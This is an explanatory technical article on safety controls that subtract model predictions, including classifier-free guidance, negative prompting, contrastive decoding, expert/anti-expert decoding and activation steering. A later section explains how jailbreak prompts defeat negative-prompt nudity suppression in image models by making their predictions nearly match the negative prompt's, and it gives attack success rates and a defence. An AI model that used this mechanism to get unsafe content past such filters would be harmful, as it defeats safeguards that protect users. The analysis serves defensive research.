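# How safety controls based on subtracting predictions fail when the baseline carries the unwanted behaviour

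## What is a baseline prediction, and which controls are built on one?

Generative models are programs that learn from large collections of images or text and then produce new material of the same kind. Most of them work in many small steps, and at each step they predict something, such as how much of a half-made picture is noise or which word is likely to come next. A developer who dislikes the results can train the model further, but leaving the model unchanged and altering its predictions while it runs usually takes fewer resources.

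Many of these run-time controls work by subtraction. The software computes two predictions under different conditions, takes the difference, multiplies it by a number and adds the product to a prediction. Developers use such controls to make pictures follow a prompt more closely, to keep nudity out of them, to make text less toxic and to make chatbots flatter less. The general recipe is

output = anchor + scale × (target − reference)

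The *target* is the prediction the control moves towards, and the *reference* is the prediction it subtracts. The *anchor* is the starting point, which is left unchanged when the difference between target and reference is zero. The *guidance scale* sets how hard the control pushes. At least one of these roles is nearly always filled by a *baseline prediction*, which is what the model predicts without the control's condition, such as an image model's output for an empty prompt or a language model's ordinary scores for the next word. How well the control works as a safety measure depends a good deal on what that baseline contains.

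### Predicting noise

Many image generators are diffusion models, which, as *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) puts it, produce a picture by reversing a gradual noising process. To train one, developers take a picture x, draw some random noise ε and mix the two:

z = a·x + b·ε

The numbers a and b set how much picture and how much noise the mixture contains. The network takes z and the noise level and outputs an estimate of ε. Training reduces the squared error between that estimate and the true noise.

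An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture, because given z and ε, one can solve the equation for x: x = (z − b·ε)/a. This is why the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) can list networks that predict noise and networks that predict the clean data as alternatives. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and runs the network. The first estimate is poor, so the software takes only a small step towards it, gets a slightly cleaner z, and runs the network again. The experiments in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) use 30 such steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as refinement from coarse to fine, and points out that it allows control because one can adjust every step.

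A text-to-image model also takes a prompt as input. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and the network uses them to predict the noise in z. An empty prompt goes through the same encoder, and the network's output is then called the *unconditional prediction*.

That output is meaningful only because the network is also trained without descriptions. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) randomly replaced the description of a training picture with a null token, so that one network learned to predict both with and without a description. Lai and colleagues give 0.1 as the typical probability of this replacement. The unconditional prediction, which the network makes when the prompt is empty, is therefore learned and reflects the training pictures as a whole. For large models, those pictures come from the web in quantities that are hard to curate fully, as Jain,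 Shibuya and colleagues (2024) note in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*.

### Classifier-free guidance and negative prompts

A diffusion model that simply receives a prompt can ignore parts of it, especially when the prompt is unusual. An early remedy, classifier guidance, used a second network that recognised the wanted content in noisy images and pushed the picture towards whatever raised that network's confidence. Ho and Salimans disliked the extra training. They also worried that the method resembled an attack on the classifier, which might raise the scores of classifier-based quality tests without making better pictures. Their replacement, classifier-free guidance, needs only the image model. In the notation now common for text-to-image models it reads

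ε̂ = ε(∅) + s × [ε(p) − ε(∅)]

Here ε(p) and ε(∅) are the noise predictions for the prompt p and the empty prompt, both for the same partly denoised image z, and s is the guidance scale. The next denoising step uses ε̂ in place of the ordinary noise prediction.

The subtraction can replace the classifier because of Bayes' rule. The log-probability that a picture fits a prompt equals the log-probability of the picture given the prompt, minus the log-probability of the picture in general, plus a constant. The two noise predictions estimate the slopes of those two terms, up to a common factor, so their difference estimates how to change the picture to fit the prompt better. Ho and Salimans caution, however, that the difference between two outputs of an unconstrained network need not match the gradient of any real classifier.

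Lai and colleagues explain that at s = 0 the prompt has no effect. At s = 1 the empty-prompt terms cancel, leaving the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1 the calculation goes past that prediction, which makes the pictures follow the prompt more closely and usually makes them less varied. Some papers define the scale differently. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w)·ε(p) − w·ε(∅), where w = 0 gives the ordinary prompted prediction, so their w is s − 1.

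Some newer image models use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (the direction and speed at which the picture should change) instead of the noise. *VSF* (2025) shows that the guidance formula stays the same, with velocities replacing the noise predictions.

*VSF* credits the next step to the user community. People found that they could put a description of what they did *not* want where the empty prompt had been:

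ε̂ = ε(n) + s × [ε(p) − ε(n)]

The new symbol n is the negative prompt, for instance "nudity". This is the standard form of negative prompting, and image-generation software widely supports it. With s = 5 the formula gives 5·ε(p) − 4·ε(n), so the negative prompt's prediction has a negative net weight. But Jain and colleagues point out that the formula uses the negative prompt as both anchor and reference. The unconditional prediction no longer appears, so the calculation starts from the unwanted content and relies on the difference between ε(p) and ε(n) to move away from it. This goes wrong when the two predictions are nearly equal, a state that Jain and colleagues call guidance collapse.

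"Negative prompting" refers to more than one rule. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) uses it to mean classifier-free guidance with an undesired prompt and the sign of the scale reversed, ε(∅) − s × [ε(n) − ε(∅)]. This equals ε(∅) + s × [ε(∅) − ε(n)], so the unconditional prediction is both anchor and target, and the negative prompt's prediction is only the reference. Jain and colleagues favour another version, ε(∅) + s × [ε(p) − ε(n)], which uses a different prediction for each role.

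### Scoring the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes an unnormalised score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The software picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

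Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because probabilities are computed by exponentiating logits, subtracting one set of logits from another amounts to dividing one set of probabilities by the other.

In *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) applied the image formula unchanged to a language model's logits. The target is the model's logits for the next token given the prompt and the text written so far. The anchor and reference are both the same model's logits with the prompt removed. The model needs no special training for this, because it can continue a text from any starting point. In their tests, a scale of 1.5 raised the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-7B from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage.

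Two predictions can share their leading content, in which case subtracting one from the other leaves only the remainder. *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows this in three image models that also work with tokens, each standing for a patch of the picture. The models had 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and always chose the highest-scoring token. Prompted logits alone produced pictures of nearly a single colour, because both the prompted and unprompted logits ranked repetition of the previous token highest. The difference between the two sets of logits produced pictures crowded with texture, because the subtraction removed the shared preference for repetition and left the lower-ranked texture. Ordinary guidance adds back enough of that texture to outweigh the repetition.

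### A strong model minus a weak one

In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) noticed that small language models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do. They therefore scored each candidate token by its log-probability under a large model (the expert) minus its log-probability under a small one (the amateur). In one pair, the expert had 13 billion parameters and the amateur had 125 million.

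This original score compares the two models' probabilities without considering how high they are, and Li and colleagues show that this causes two problems. First, a token that is almost certainly right can score below bad ones. The models they used split "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability close to 0.99, so the difference is only 0.0006. Second, a nonsensical token can score too high. In a passage about Hawaii, "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one. Both probabilities are negligible, but their ratio is so large that "NetMessage" got the highest score of all. Li and colleagues dealt with both problems by adding a filter that discards every token whose probability under the large model is less than a tenth of the most probable token's.

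O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the filter and gave the score an anchor:

score = z(strong) + β × [z(strong) − z(weak)]

Here z(strong) and z(weak) are the two models' logits for the same token, and β is the scale. When β = 0, the formula gives the strong model's ordinary logits. O'Brien and Lewis mostly used β = 0.5. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) still gives this formula as the standard form of contrastive decoding.

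A variant for models that describe images needs only one model. *CONCOR* (2026) gives the rule as the logits for the real image plus α times the difference between those logits and the logits for an altered image. The aim is to make words less likely if the model would produce them whatever the image showed.

### Experts and anti-experts

In the methods so far, with the exception of the version that Jain and colleagues favour, one prediction fills two roles. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, use three separate language models:

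output logits = z(base) + α × [z(expert) − z(anti-expert)]

In DExperts, the base is the model whose text is to be improved, for instance GPT-2 Large. The expert is a model tuned on comments that no human rater had marked as toxic, and the anti-expert is a model tuned on comments that at least half the raters had marked as toxic. Each token's probability under the base model is multiplied by (expert probability ÷ anti-expert probability)^α, and softmax then rescales the results to sum to 1. The scale α was 2 in the main experiments.

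One of their prompts is "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where the anti-expert makes "her" more likely than "his". Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are the only two candidates and the base gives "her" a logit of 2.0 and "his" 1.5, which makes "her" 62% likely. The expert gives them 1.0 and 1.5, and the anti-expert gives them 3.0 and 1.5. With α = 2, the logit for "her" becomes 2.0 + 2 × (1.0 − 3.0) = −2.0, while "his" stays at 1.5, so the probability of "her" falls to about 3%. If the expert had also given "her" 3.0, the difference between expert and anti-expert would have been zero for both words, and "her" would have stayed at 62%.

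The anchor in this scheme is a third model, separate from the two being compared, and it need not resemble them. A technique called proxy-tuning depends on this. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) uses Llama 3.1 8B, which has no chat training, as the anchor. The expert is a chat-trained 1-billion-parameter model from another family, OLMo 2, and the anti-expert is its counterpart without chat training. The difference between the two small models' predictions stands in for the effect of chat training on the large one.

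Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the expert with the base model. That gives (1 + α)·z(base) − α·z(anti-expert), which is the contrastive decoding formula with a toxic model as the weak model. O'Brien and Lewis describe contrastive decoding as DExperts with the strong model serving as both base and expert.

### Adding a direction to the activations

A language model computes its logits in a stack of layers. Between layers, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's *activation*. In GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, the list has 1,600 entries. Each layer reads the list and adds its result to it, and the final list determines the logits. Activation steering applies the subtraction to these intermediate lists.

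Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations to get a *steering vector*. They multiplied this vector by a coefficient and added it to the activations while the model continued other text. Without the vector, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", while with it the continuation began "you are so beautiful".

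A single pair of words gives a noisy vector, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. These paired examples are the *contrast set*. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end, one for the behaviour in question and one for its opposite. Since everything else in the pair is identical, Panickssery and colleagues reason, everything else cancels. In the compact notation of *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025), the rule is

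A′(x) = A(x) + α × [mean of A(x₊) − mean of A(x₋)]

A(x) is the activation at the chosen layer for the user's text x. The examples x₊ show the behaviour and the examples x₋ show its opposite. A positive α increases the behaviour and a negative α reduces it. Panickssery and colleagues built a vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, and asked Llama 2 about eating only dessert at every meal. With α at 2, the model called the diet a great idea, and with α at −2, it declined to recommend it. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors of this kind with α from −1.5 to 1.5, where 0 is the unsteered model.

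Some methods related to this recipe fit the pattern more loosely. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the common ones, including one that shifts only selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) and one that uses the main axis of variation among the differences instead of their average.

Steering differs from the other families in two ways. First, guidance and contrastive decoding recompute their difference at every step for the current image or text, whereas a steering vector is computed in advance from other texts and added unchanged in every conversation. Its size does not depend on what the anchor already contains. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls it a major limitation that the method ignores how much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context. Second, steering changes an activation,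 which later layers still have to turn into an output. The formula holds exactly at the layer where the vector is added, but the later layers transform the result in ways that simple arithmetic does not capture.

### Which prediction plays which role

| Method | Anchor | Target | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | empty prompt | prompt | empty prompt |
| Standard negative prompting | negative prompt | prompt | negative prompt |
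| Negative prompting, reversed sign | empty prompt | empty prompt | negative prompt |
| Negative prompting, unconditional anchor | empty prompt | prompt | negative prompt |
| Contrastive decoding, with anchor | strong model | strong model | weak model |
| Visual contrastive decoding | real image | real image | altered image |
| Expert and anti-expert | base model | expert | anti-expert |
| Activation steering | activation for the user's text | average over positive examples | average over negative examples |

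Classifier-free guidance and standard negative prompting use the same prediction as both anchor and reference. The anchor and reference come from different models in the expert and anti-expert form, and from different texts in steering.

The rows for contrastive decoding and classifier-free guidance look different partly because of how the formulas are written. If a method uses only two predictions, T and R, then R + s × (T − R) = T + (s − 1) × (T − R), so either prediction can be the anchor if the scale is adjusted to match. Zhou and colleagues, for example, write classifier-free guidance with the prompted prediction as the anchor. Both forms give the same output, and when T and R are equal, that output is their shared value. With three predictions, the anchor can't be swapped in this way, and it adds its own content, which may be absent from both sides of the subtraction.

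The same problem can arise with a cookbook. Suppose a publisher releases a second edition and gives owners of the first a sheet listing every change. Both editions include a recipe that involves leaving rice on the counter overnight, which can cause food poisoning. Because the recipe didn't change, it isn't on the sheet, and an owner who copies every listed change into the old book still has the unsafe recipe.

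## When does unwanted behaviour in the baseline cancel, survive or grow?

Whether a subtraction removes an unwanted trait depends on how much of the trait each prediction contains. Take a single trait, such as nudity in a picture, and write a for its amount in the anchor, t for its amount in the target and r for its amount in the reference. With w as the guidance scale, the general recipe becomes

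trait in the output = a + w × (t − r)

Here w is the s of the image formulas above, not the w of Ho and Salimans. The trait cancels completely when w × (r − t) equals a. If t equals r, the output has as much of the trait as the anchor. If t is larger than r, the output has more.

In classifier-free guidance the empty prompt supplies both the anchor and the reference, so a = r. Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, give 7.5 as the published scale for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator. At that scale, small changes in t and r lead to very different results:

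| Empty prompt (a = r) | User's prompt (t) | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 7.5 × 0 = 1 | the trait survives |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 + 7.5 × (−0.2) = −0.5 | overcorrection |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 2.3 | amplification |

When the prompted prediction has a fifth less of the trait than the baseline, guidance pushes the amount of the trait below zero. The output then moves in the opposite direction, which might show up as people wearing more clothes than the prompt called for. The trait cancels exactly when t is 6.5/7.5 of r, or about 87%. At a scale of 1.5, which Sanchez and colleagues used for LLaMA-7B, t would have to fall to a third of r.

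An unsafe baseline therefore does not always pass the unwanted trait on to the output. It can even reduce the trait, because when a = r the formula becomes w × t − (w − 1) × r, which subtracts the baseline. If a developer cleaned up only the empty-prompt prediction, taking r from 1 to 0.8 while t stayed at 1, the trait in the output would more than double. In practice, one network usually makes both predictions, so cleaning one would probably change the other. In controls with a separate anchor, such as DExperts, the anchor counts positively at every scale, so a cleaner anchor always means less of the trait in the output.

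### Where the arithmetic breaks

The predictions add up in exactly this way because the software computes this combination of numbers at every step. Treating nudity or toxicity as another number that adds up with them is a simplification.

*No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how training data leads to unsafe pictures, tested that idea by removing an "unsafe direction" from a text encoder's output while the model drew 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts. The direction was the difference between the encoder's average output over 400 unsafe prompts and its average over 400 safe ones. If the trait were a single quantity along that direction, removing it should have made unsafe pictures rarer. The unsafe rate was 15.6% before and 16.8% after, a change within the margin of error, and removing a random direction gave 15.4%. This rules out only one direction in one encoder's output, which is a different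 object from the noise prediction. Treating the trait as a fixed amount is also difficult because about 40% of the prompts in the same runs gave unsafe pictures from some random starting points and safe ones from others, so the "amount" in a prompt is closer to a probability.

Traits can also interfere with each other. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, prove that adding several differences to one anchor gives the intended combination if each difference changes its own set of pixels and those sets are independent of each other. Their theory also covers abstract features, but it doesn't then guarantee that ordinary sampling will produce that combination. In their examples, a model could combine "photo of a dog" with "photo, with red hat", but combining the dog with "photo of a horse" gave odd results because both prompts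 control the subject of the picture.

A trait also doesn't have to change in proportion to the scale. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) used a simplified language model to derive that, as a steering vector is scaled up, most tokens become more likely, reach a peak and then become less likely. Their experiments on eleven language models supported this. The formula predicts the direction of a trait's change better than its size.

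### Three failures

Even as a rough guide, the formula separates three failures that can look alike in the output and need different remedies.

A trait survives when target and reference share it, though the control may still work well for everything else. For example, guidance can make a picture match its prompt more closely while the nudity stays at the anchor's level. Raising the scale w doesn't reduce the nudity, because w multiplies a difference of zero, but it does enlarge every other difference. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (Jiang and Ma, 2026) lists less variety and oversaturated colours among the usual side effects of strong guidance, so the developer may cause these side effects without making the output any safer.

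The whole difference can also vanish if the target and reference predictions are identical. This is guidance collapse, and it leaves only the anchor. When the anchor is an empty prompt, the result is an ordinary unprompted picture, which may or may not be safe. In standard negative prompting, the result is the unwanted content itself.

Finally, the *reference may contain something of its own*, and subtracting that produces a correction of the wrong size or in the wrong direction. Bradley and colleagues observed this in simple computer-generated scenes. Each target prediction placed one object at a fixed location, and they added up the differences between target and reference for up to nine locations. When the anchor and reference were an empty scene, this worked for several objects before the pictures deteriorated. When they were the unconditional prediction, which places one object at a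 random location, combining many locations often produced no objects at all.

The trait formula, extended to nine differences, helps to explain this. Count the objects at one of the nine locations. With an empty scene as the baseline, the anchor contributes 0, the difference for that location contributes 1 and the other eight contribute nothing, which makes 1. Now suppose that the unconditional prediction has an object at each location a ninth of the time. The sum is

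1/9 + (1 − 1/9) + 8 × (0 − 1/9) = 1/9

Each of the eight other differences subtracts a ninth of an object, so almost nothing remains. The two cases have the same targets and differ only in the baseline.

In language models, a similar problem can arise when the two models learned from different texts. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which the weak model favours "Biden" over "Trump" more than the strong model does. Subtracting the weak model's predictions shifts the output towards "Trump", so it might name Trump as the US president for 2020 to 2024.

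In *Unconditional Priors Matter!*, Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in image models fine-tuned for new tasks. Fine-tuning had made the models' unconditional predictions much worse than those of the original model. The researchers replaced only the unconditional predictions, using those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead. For Zero-1-to-3, which shows an object from a new viewpoint, LPIPS, a measure of visible error, fell from 0.182 to 0.163. They tested Versatile Diffusion, which makes variations of a picture, using FID, a measure of how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones. Its FID fell from 8.38 to 6.68, and to 6.29 when the unconditional predictions came from PixArt-α, a separately developed model.

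The unconditional prediction was both anchor and reference, so this experiment can't show which role did the damage. The formula suggests overcorrection rather than a leak. If a flaw of size r is in the baseline but not in the target, it comes out as −(w − 1) × r, which has the opposite sign to the original flaw at any scale w above 1.

### The same calculation with probabilities

For language models there is a more exact version, because adding logits multiplies probabilities:

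output ∝ anchor × (target ÷ reference)^w

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to"; the software still has to rescale the results to sum to 1, as in the DExperts method of Liu and colleagues.

The rescaling has a side effect. Suppose that the base model is choosing between three tokens, two of them bad. The anti-expert's training covered one of the bad tokens, so the expert gives it a tenth of the anti-expert's probability. Expert and anti-expert agree on the other two tokens. With w = 2, the calculation goes like this:

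| Token | Base | Expert ÷ anti-expert | Base × ratio² | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, covered | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.4% |
| Bad, not covered | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 42.7% |
| Good | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 56.9% |

Only the relative sizes of the three ratios matter, because a factor common to all three would cancel. The covered token nearly disappears, and the other two split its share in proportion to their original probabilities. The uncovered bad token rises from 30% to about 43%, although neither the expert nor the anti-expert singled it out.

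The output is still safer overall, since the chance of a bad token falls from 60% to 43%. But a larger scale would barely reduce it further, because even with the covered token gone, the uncovered one would have a probability of 42.9%. A developer who tested only for the kind of language in the anti-expert's training data would see a fall from 30% to 0.4% and might think the problem was solved.

The anchor also determines which tokens are available. Liu and colleagues cut the base model's list down to its likely tokens before applying the expert and anti-expert. They do this to keep out nonsense, but it also prevents the expert from adding a good token to which the base model assigns a very low probability, so if every token left on the list is bad, the output will be bad too.

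Without the anchor, subtraction would remove the models' shared knowledge along with their shared faults, because it can't distinguish the two. Chang and colleagues describe a question whose clues point to "bees". A small and a large model both predict that answer, but only the large one also predicts "invertebrates". Subtracting the small model's scores puts "invertebrates" first, even though many invertebrates can't fly and so don't fit the clues. Chang and colleagues call this "obvious blindness".

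For images, the probability form describes each noise level separately, but not the finished pictures. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows this with an exactly solvable case in which each "picture" is a single number. The unconditional numbers have a variance of 2 and the conditional numbers have a variance of 1. At a scale of 7.5, the probability form implies a variance of about 0.24. The exact solution gives 0.14 for a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step and 0.011 for one that doesn't.

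Jiang and Ma worked out the missing factor for samplers without fresh noise. It lowers a picture's probability according to the squared gap between the target's and the reference's slopes (the directions in which each makes a picture more likely), summed over all the steps that lead to the picture. This penalty grows quickly with the scale w, since the factor's exponent contains w × (w − 1), which is 48.75 at a scale of 7.5. If the target's and reference's slopes agree at every step, the picture is not penalised, so after rescaling it gains probability at the expense of the others, much like the uncovered token.

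### What a reference must contain

Subtraction removes a fault only if the reference shows the same fault more strongly than the target does. A reference that has only other faults won't work, because those faults lead to overcorrections.

*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) tested this condition directly. Its method, autoguidance, uses a smaller or less trained version of an image model as both reference and anchor. Both versions receive the same label or prompt. Karras and colleagues expected the weaker version to make "broadly similar errors in the same regions, only stronger". To test whether this similarity mattered, they started with a good model (FID 2.56) and deliberately damaged it.

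One kind of damage was dropout, which switches off a random part of the network. With 5% dropout the target's FID rose to 4.98, and with 10% the reference's rose to 15.00. Guiding the target with the reference at a scale of 2.25 brought the FID back to 2.55. The other kind was extra noise in the input, 10% for the target and 20% for the reference, which raised their FIDs to 3.96 and 9.73. Guidance at a scale of 2.00 brought the FID back to 2.56. But when one model had dropout and the other had extra noise, no amount of guidance improved the pictures.

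The trait formula fits these results well. In both matched tests the reference had twice the target's damage, so t = 1 and a = r = 2. The output is 2 − w, which reaches zero at w = 2, close to the best scales in the experiment. In the mismatched tests the reference lacked the target's damage, so the formula gives w, and any scale above 1 makes that damage worse.

Autoguidance also worked without deliberate damage. A smaller reference with a sixteenth of the training lowered the model's FID from 2.56 to 1.34, compared with 2.23 for classifier-free guidance. But training the reference on less data did not seem to help, and adding artificial damage to an undamaged model "did not work at all". Karras and colleagues also tried, without success, a target whose numbers had been rounded to save computing time, with a more coarsely rounded copy as the reference. That result fits the condition poorly,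 since coarser rounding looks like the same fault in a stronger form. Perhaps the rounding errors at the two levels were too unrelated to cancel. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) nevertheless proposes dropout during generation as an ideal way to make a reference, on the argument that a thinned-out copy must share the full model's limitations.

Newer experiments by Backour and colleagues cast doubt on error cancellation as the general reason why guidance improves pictures. If guidance cancelled errors, the guided prediction should be more accurate. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, guidance at the published scale of 4.5 improved the pictures but made the prediction less accurate at every step, with up to four times the error. Backour and colleagues also guided Stable Diffusion 1.5 away from CommonCanvas, a model trained on Creative Commons pictures, and CommonCanvas away from Stable Diffusion 1.5.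 The pictures improved in both cases. Cancelling a shared fault can't explain both improvements, because each model would need to have more of the fault than the other.

Their own explanation is that a model's predictions vary too little compared with real pictures, and that guidance restores the missing variation. A rule based on this idea gives a scale of 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, very close to the published 7.5. However, not every pair of models works in both directions, and the theory leaves out what the prompt contributes. The theory also concerns overall quality, so it doesn't overturn the result with matched damage. But it does undermine the inference that better pictures mean a fault has cancelled, because guidance can improve a model's FID without removing any particular error.

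The condition also applies to text. Li and colleagues advise choosing a weak model that shows the behaviour one wants to reduce in the strong model. They found that a very crude weak model, based on counts of short word sequences, made the text worse because its errors were too frequent to isolate the strong model's failings. In the experiments of *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025), the best weak model was an early version of the strong one, and models weakened by dropout did not consistently match it. The paper also warns that contrastive decoding may amplify the strong model's biases. By the formula, that should happen whenever a bias is greater in the strong model than in the weak one.

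In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined which errors subtraction corrects in models that answer questions about sound recordings. The two most effective references were the same model given no recording and the same model given the recording with added noise. For one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, the reference output was full of hesitation, with tokens such as "Hmm" and "Sorry". Subtraction corrected 41.2% of the cases in which this model had wrongly denied receiving any audio, and 34.2% of its guesses and refusals. It corrected only 22.8% of the wrong answers that came with reasoning and 19.1% of those that the model asserted without reasoning.

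Another model, Audio Flamingo 3, made almost only errors of the last kind. On MMAU, a test of understanding speech, sound and music, its accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.9% with one reference and 72.8% with the other. This result is weaker evidence for the condition than the deliberately damaged image models provide, because hesitant answers may be easier to correct than confident ones whatever the reference. It does support Lin and colleagues' advice to check on a small sample what kinds of error a model makes before computing a second prediction at every step.

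## Why can a negative prompt bring back what it names?

Image models handle negation badly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, found that telling a model in the ordinary prompt to forget a concept hardly reduced how much of it appeared in the pictures. Image software offers a separate field for negative prompts instead, and the standard formula, given earlier, uses the negative prompt's prediction as its anchor:

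ε̂ = ε(n) + s × [ε(p) − ε(n)]

Using the prediction for the negative prompt "nudity" as the anchor does little harm when the main prompt asks for something quite different, such as a mountain lake. The difference between the two predictions is then large, and multiplying it by the scale moves the output far from the anchor. Jailbreak prompts, which attackers write to get forbidden content past a control, can get past this one without mentioning nudity, as long as they make the model predict nearly the same noise as the negative prompt does.

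### A proof that suppression fades

Jain and colleagues call the distance between the two predictions the alignment gap, δ. To get it, one subtracts one list of numbers from the other, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root. Their proof starts by moving ε(n) to the left of the standard formula:

ε̂ − ε(n) = s × [ε(p) − ε(n)]

Taking the length of both sides then gives

distance from the output to the negative prompt's prediction = s × δ

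At a scale of 7.5, the output is 15 units away from the negative prompt's prediction when the gap is 2, but only 1.5 units away when the gap is 0.2. The proof shows that suppression weakens steadily as the gap shrinks to zero, the point at which the guidance collapse described earlier occurs.

In the limiting case, ε(p) and ε(n) are identical, so the output is the plain prediction for the attacker's prompt. The negative prompt no longer removes any nudity, though it doesn't add any that the attacker's prompt lacked.

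The proof uses only algebra and holds for every model, but it gives only a distance, not a direction, and the direction matters. When Jain and colleagues raised the scale from 7.5 to 20 on three sets of jailbreak prompts from the Ring-A-Bell benchmark, attack success rates rose from 17.89–34.74% to 42.11–57.89%. The change in scale would have had no effect if the gap had been zero. They attribute the rise to a small remaining gap, whose pull towards what the attacker wants is amplified by a larger scale.

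The trait formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the negative prompt's prediction contains 1 unit of nudity and the jailbreak prompt's contains 1.05. At a scale of 7.5, the output has 1 + 7.5 × 0.05 = 1.375 units, and at 20 it has 2. Some attacks may therefore succeed because the difference between the predictions adds nudity instead of removing it, which is a separate fault from the difference vanishing.

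### How often the gap is small

Jain and colleagues measured the gap, δ, at each denoising step for ordinary prompts and for the Ring-A-Bell jailbreak set K16. The gap was below 1.0 with a probability of 0.39 for the jailbreak prompts and 0.10 for the ordinary ones.

These figures count individual image generation steps, so they do not mean that 39% of the jailbreak prompts succeeded or that guidance collapsed throughout 39% of the pictures. At 61% of the steps under jailbreak prompts, the gap was 1.0 or more. The value 1.0 is one point on a curve and has no special role in the proof, but under jailbreak prompts the gap fell below every threshold more often and was smaller throughout sampling.

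The measurement supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Jain and colleagues did not report whether the steps with small gaps belonged to the unsafe pictures. They also note that many jailbreak prompts, unlike ordinary ones, look like random strings of words. A third group of equally garbled but harmless prompts would have shown how much of the smaller gap comes from the garbling.

### Moving the anchor, then closing the gap

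Their method, TraSCE (short for trajectory steering for concept suppression), makes two changes. The first is to switch to the version of the formula that starts from the empty prompt:

ε̂ = ε(∅) + s × [ε(p) − ε(n)]

By the same algebra, the output is now s × δ away from the unconditional prediction. The difference fades exactly as fast as before, but once it is gone, the output is the model's prediction for an empty prompt. The formula comes from earlier work on combining several prompts, and Jain and colleagues proposed it as a defence.

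A jailbreak prompt can still influence the picture through whatever difference remains. The second change is meant to remove that influence, and it adds a little work to every denoising step:

1. The network makes its three predictions, ε(∅), ε(p) and ε(n), for the half-finished picture z.
2. The software computes the gap δ and a score, −exp(−δ²/2σ²), which is close to 0 for a large gap and reaches −1 when the gap is zero.
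3. It works out which small change to z would lower the score, and shifts z that way. A setting called λ determines how far.
4. It combines the three predictions with the new formula and takes the usual denoising step from the shifted picture.

Lowering the score shrinks the gap, so the software deliberately causes guidance collapse. With the new anchor, a closed gap means the jailbreak prompt no longer steers the picture, whereas causing collapse with the old anchor would be self-defeating.

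The exponential is meant to spare ordinary prompts. It multiplies the size of the shift by exp(−δ²/2σ²), which shrinks as the gap δ grows. With σ = 1, the setting for nudity, this factor is 0.61 at a gap of 1, 0.14 at a gap of 2 and 0.01 at a gap of 3. When Jain and colleagues used the squared gap as the score instead, without this factor, the shifts disturbed harmless pictures too. They also tried an on-off switch that used the new formula below a chosen gap and ordinary guidance above it. Switching at a gap of 1.5 or less let through between 5.26% and 17.80% of the attacks, and switching at 3.0 stopped nearly all of them but made ordinary pictures clearly worse.

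### What each change contributed

Jain and colleagues tested the changes separately on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attack success rate is the share of pictures in which a program called NudeNet detected nudity. The three Ring-A-Bell sets differ in prompt length. The last column gives the FID of pictures made from ordinary prompts, where lower is better.

| Anchor | Steering step | K77 | K38 | K16 | FID |
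|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | no | 17.89% | 28.42% | 34.74% | 18.33 |
| Negative prompt | yes | 10.63% | 10.63% | 13.82% | 18.45 |
| Empty prompt | no | 4.21% | 10.52% | 11.57% | 18.59 |
| Empty prompt | yes | 1.05% | 2.10% | 2.10% | 17.41 |

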